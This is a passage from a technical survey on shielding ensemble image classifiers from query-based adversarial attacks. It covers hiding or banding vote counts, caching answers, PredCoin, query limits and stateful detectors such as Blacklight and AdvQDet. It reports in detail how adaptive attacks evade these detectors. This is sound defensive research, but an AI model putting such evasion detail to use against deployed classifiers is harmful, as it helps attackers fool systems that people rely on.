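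The threshold version of PATE also reveals information through its abstentions, which Wang and colleagues' method doesn't use. On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues set the threshold at 200 votes and added noise with a standard deviation of 150 before comparing the leading count with it. A unanimous vote of 250 then gets an answer 63% of the time, and a leading count of 117 gets one 29% of the time. An attacker could therefore estimate the leading count directly by counting abstentions, even if the returned label never changed.

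All of these methods need fresh noise at every query. If the system stored its first answer to an input and returned it each time, repeating the query would reveal nothing more.

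## Limiting what queries reveal

A system owner can reveal less about the vote, make the answers less useful to an attacker, or limit how many queries each user may send. Most of these measures do not change the ensemble's decision boundary, so the inputs that fool it still exist but are harder for an attacker to find.

### Returning the label alone

If a classifier publishes only its label, attackers can't see how the votes shift before the label changes. The PDFrate experiments give little reason to think this stops them, since the label-only search also succeeded on every file, though it had extra guidance from the attacker's own test.

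Hiding the vote count deprives honest users of a measure of confidence. In the earlier example of seven independent members, each right on 90% of inputs, a 4–3 majority is right only 90% of the time. These votes occur on 2.6% of inputs but account for 94% of the ensemble's errors, so a user who could see the count would know which few answers to check. Real members share mistakes, so the difference in reliability between close votes and other votes would be smaller in practice.

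Limiting what queries reveal also withholds information that auditors could use. Wang and colleagues argue that ensemble members tend to disagree about people from groups that are scarce in the training data. That disagreement could help an auditor find groups the system serves badly, but it could also help an attacker guess who belongs to them.

### Rounded fractions and agreement bands

Instead of hiding the vote count, the owner can round it or report a band such as "strong" or "weak" agreement. Each band edge creates another boundary, like the label's, where a change in one member's vote changes the band. A hard-label attacker can search for this boundary by treating a change of band as a success.

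The next table shows what this means for seven members that all start out correct, with perpendicular boundaries at distance 1. The last column assumes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel value.

| Published with the label | Vote at which the output first changes | Distance from the original | Noisy queries that change the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 6–1 | 1.00 | 1 in 7 |
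| Band edge between 6 and 5 votes | 5–2 | 1.41 | 1 in 100 |
| Band edge between 5 and 4 votes | 4–3 | 1.73 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Nothing | 3–4 | 2.00 | 1 in 110,000 |

Wide bands hide early progress from an attacker who starts at the original image. They are less effective against an attacker who starts from a wrongly labelled image, because the line back to the original crosses the band edges as well as the label's boundary, and the attacker can locate each crossing with about ten queries.

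Rounding has the same effect in a large forest. If PDFrate reported its 1,000 votes in ten equal bands, there would be nine boundaries between bands, and the label already reveals one of them. If 95% of the trees vote against a file, about 50 must switch before the band changes, whereas a single switch changes the exact fraction.

The best single cutoff in the seven-member example is between 5 and 4 votes. It separates out the 4–3 votes, which account for most of the errors, and an attacker sees the vote cross it only when one more switched vote would change the label.

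### Storing answers or fixing the random draw

The owner of a system with randomized voting can make repeated identical queries useless to an attacker by storing the first answer to each input, or by deriving the random draw from the input so that the same input always gets the same draw.

Wang and colleagues agree that always giving the same answer to a repeated query would in theory stop their attack on PATE. But they point out that an attacker could alter the input slightly, so that it no longer matches the stored query but still gets the same prediction. If each near-copy gets fresh noise and the members vote as before, 1,000 near-copies reveal the margin just as accurately as 1,000 exact repeats. The system also can't store answers if it keeps queries confidential or has no central party that sees them.

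Fixed answers should do little against HopSkipJump or PopSkipJump, because the queries they use to estimate a direction are nearly all different images anyway.

The drawback for honest users is that an unlucky draw becomes permanent, so someone who gets the wrong label can no longer discover this by asking again. With PATE's noise at σ = 40 and a vote of 117 to 99, the runner-up beats the leader in about 38% of draws.

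### Altering answers to suspected probes

*PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021) proposes a defence aimed at the step in which hard-label attacks estimate a direction. A small second network takes the classifier's three highest class probabilities and classifies the input as either an ordinary image or a probe near the boundary. If the input is classified as a probe, the system returns the second most likely label half the time. At that flip rate, the returned labels contain no signal that an attacker could recover by averaging.

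The table shows the median L2 perturbation that HopSkipJump reached with 30,000 queries, and the accuracy that the defence cost on ordinary images.

| Task | Without PredCoin | With PredCoin | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.51 | 2.85 | 0.17 |
| Traffic signs | 0.46 | 1.85 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.098 | 0.564 | 1.16 |
| ImageNet | 1.02 | 8.43 | 6.31 |

PredCoin slows HopSkipJump but doesn't stop it. Against a CIFAR-10 network defended by PredCoin, the attack's median perturbation fell to 0.431 after 50,000 queries. In HopSkipJump's original tests, the median for an undefended CIFAR-10 network fell to 0.56 after 1,000 queries. PredCoin may therefore have increased the number of queries needed about thirtyfold, though the two networks differed.

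Region-based classification, which takes a vote among nearby points, resisted HopSkipJump better than PredCoin did under the L2 measure, without losing accuracy on CIFAR-10. But it took 29 times as long as the plain network to classify an image, compared with 1.2 times for PredCoin.

Guo and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. When the attacker sent each probe at least five times, PredCoin could no longer disrupt the direction estimate, although the resulting images fooled the system only half the time. They then tied each flip to the input, so that repeated queries get the same answer. In their tests this version withstood the repeated queries, but the accuracy loss rose to about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 on ImageNet.

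That version has a weakness the paper doesn't discuss. About half of the suspected inputs that the network labels correctly get a wrong label every time. Some of these new errors are closer to the original image than the real boundary is.

An ensemble could treat a narrow vote as a sign of a probe, but acting on that sign would make it less accurate. If the seven-member system above decided every 4–3 vote by coin flip, its error rate would rise from 0.27% to about 1.3%.

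### Limits on queries

A query limit works best against attacks that need many repeated queries, because it doesn't reduce what any single answer reveals. For example, detecting through PATE's noise that one member has switched its vote can take well over a thousand queries, so a limit of a few hundred would prevent it.

Limiting queries works less well against the newest search methods. Liu and colleagues report that one version of DPAttack fooled an ordinary ImageNet network on 20.5% of images within 5 queries and 37% within 10, using perturbations of L-infinity size 0.05. Against a large CLIP model, which matches images to text descriptions, another version succeeded on 39.5% of images within 50 queries and 78.5% within 1,000.

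A query limit strict enough to stop these attacks would also exclude many legitimate customers. Wang and colleagues note that their attack on PATE uses about as many queries as an ordinary client training a student model. A per-account limit restrains an attacker only if opening another account is expensive.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Hard-label attacks send long runs of very similar images, and most customers presumably don't. A stateful detector stores earlier queries and checks for such runs. Because it examines the queries and not the votes, it can be used with an ensemble without modification.

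Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first detector that looks for adversarial examples by comparing each query with earlier ones from the same account. A small network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike. The system measures the average distance between a new query's list and the 50 closest lists from the account's earlier queries, and cancels the account if that distance is too small. The researchers chose the cutoff so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if someone submitted them in random order.

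The evaluation counted how many times the detector would catch an attacker before a CIFAR-10 attack succeeded, which is roughly the number of accounts the attacker would need. NES estimates gradients from random changes to the input. The disguised versions of the attacks altered each query to make it look less like the others.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
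| NES, labels only | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Boundary Attack, disguised | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| NES, disguised | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

The unmodified attacks triggered an alarm about every 51 queries. That is almost as often as possible, since the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and can clear its memory after each alarm. An attack that finishes within 50 queries, as DPAttack often does, therefore never triggers an alarm.

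Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimated that if a system remembered each user's last 10,000 queries, avoiding every alarm with a single account would raise an attacker's cost per adversarial image from about $20 to $1,500. Storage would cost the system's owner less than a cent per user per month. False alarms are a bigger problem. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a customer who sent 100,000 varied images would trigger about 100 alarms, and the researchers acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. Guo and colleagues object that nobody has shown that ordinary users don't send similar queries. Someone who submits successive frames of a video would certainly send similar queries.

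Chen, Carlini and Wagner calculate that each account cancellation could also reveal about 5.6 bits about the detector to the attacker. Delaying cancellations can lower this to 4.4 bits, but a direct attack might then need only half as many accounts. They also mention some evidence that detection is harder when the system returns confidence scores. Publishing vote fractions could therefore also weaken a detector, by letting the attacker finish in fewer queries.

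### Detectors and the attacks that followed

*Blacklight* (2020) replaced the similarity network with short fingerprints of each image, which are faster to compare. It reports catching many attacks after a few queries. It also caught all simulated attacks of one kind that estimated the gradient perfectly and 81% of another kind.

Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight with a limit of 100 queries per image. It detected HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA every time, after an average of nine, five and two queries respectively. It detected the ordinary version of DPAttack on 76.5% of images, and that version succeeded on 24.5%. After adapting DPAttack to Blacklight, they report no detections and success on 43% of images. This result covers only one network and 200 images, but it shows that Blacklight's earlier results don't extend to every short attack.

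Papers on several newer detectors claimed that the detectors always stopped OARS, an adaptive attack that had defeated Blacklight and others. Ali, Azad and colleagues tested three of these detectors in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. GWAD classifies the pattern of changes between consecutive queries, QPA links similar queries into graphs, and AdvQDet compares image encodings. The table gives the results at an L-infinity perturbation size of 0.05, with up to five attempts per image for QPA and ten for AdvQDet.

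| Detector | Claimed success of OARS | Attack success in the later test | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | 0% | over 99% | 0.7% |
| QPA | 0% | 67.5% | 20.1% |
| AdvQDet | 0% | 39.0% | 54.7% |

The standard Square attack defeated GWAD, and a stronger version of it defeated QPA. Only AdvQDet required a new attack designed to avoid detection. Adding random cropping to AdvQDet reduced that attack's success rate to 21.5%. All these attacks used output scores, so their success rates may overstate the danger to a system that hides its votes. Ali and colleagues left label-only attacks for later work.

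AdvQDet can also give honest users wrong labels. On a set of German traffic signs, it falsely flagged 99.5% of the 80 km/h signs tested, and 73% even with a stricter standard of similarity. It answers a flagged query with the stored label of the most similar earlier image, which may show a different sign.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026) reports that OARS succeeds against its detector only by adding a lot of visible noise, and argues that other adaptive attacks would have to do the same. The three detectors above had also withstood OARS, so that argument needs to be tested with attacks designed for the new detector.

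Stateful detectors cannot catch an attack prepared entirely on another model. When Chen, Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on one network and sent them to a second, the second network misclassified 59% to 74% of them. Training the second network on adversarial examples from several models reduced this to about 14% to 16%, but raised its error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

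### Who should see the margins

Owners can keep some of the value of vote margins by giving them only to trusted parties, such as auditors or the staff who review doubtful cases. An attacker with only public access then learns nothing from the margins unless someone leaks the data or a password. However, ordinary users still can't tell a 4–3 vote from a 7–0 vote, and the auditors may learn private facts about the people in the queries.

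Releasing the margins after a delay keeps them available to everyone, but an attacker who needs them to choose the next step can take only one step per delay. With a delay of one day, a 20-step search takes about 20 days. The delay doesn't reduce what a batch of queries reveals, so it is a weak defence against someone who can send many useful queries at once.

Aggregated reports hide individual votes better. Suppose the owner publishes the average margin over 10,000 queries, and margins typically vary by about two votes from one query to the next. If one member switches its vote on a single query, the average moves by 0.0002, far less than its random variation of about 0.02. But an attacker who submits 1,000 near-copies can visibly move the average, by 0.2, so the owner would have to limit how much any one account contributes. Auditors can use such reports to see that agreement is falling,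 but the reports don't help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer.

Abstaining without publishing counts helps that user. With a threshold of five votes out of seven, the system withholds exactly the 4–3 answers, which account for 94% of the errors. For most users, this is probably a better compromise than publishing the count. However, abstaining adds a boundary between answering and refusing, and it helps an attacker who wants the system to refuse an input.

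### Testing the output that users will receive

An evaluator needs at least three kinds of attack, because each answers a different question about the system.

| Attack | What the attacker receives | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The members, their gradients and the voting rule | How many images someone can fool if nothing stays hidden |
| Score-based | The exact counts, fractions or bands that the system will publish | How much the published detail helps an attacker |
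| Hard-label | The label or abstention, with the system's actual randomness and stored answers | How far an attacker can get without any vote information |

The score-based test would no longer be valid if the system published the members' average probability, which changes smoothly, instead of vote fractions. If the system will publish only labels, the test shows how much a leak of the votes would help an attacker.

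An evaluation can separate the effect of publishing the votes from the effect of voting itself by running the same search method against the ensemble with the votes, against the ensemble without them, and against a single member. It should report results at several query limits, because attacks that do equally well with thousands of queries can differ widely at 50.

If the system can abstain, the evaluator should search separately for inputs that the system mislabels and inputs that make it abstain. The evaluator should also test an attack through a substitute model, because hiding votes and detecting similar queries may not affect that attack.

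For systems with a stateful detector, Ali and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms, trying several perturbation sizes, restarting the attack from different random seeds and using an attack designed for that detector. They also recommend testing both L2 and L-infinity perturbations. The Square attack succeeded against QPA on 1% of images under an L2 limit but on 32.5% under an L-infinity limit. False-alarm tests should use images like those customers send, since a detector that works on varied photographs can fail on traffic signs.

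The evaluator should repeat the score-based and hard-label tests whenever the owner changes the output, because even one new agreement band adds a boundary that the earlier attacks could not search.
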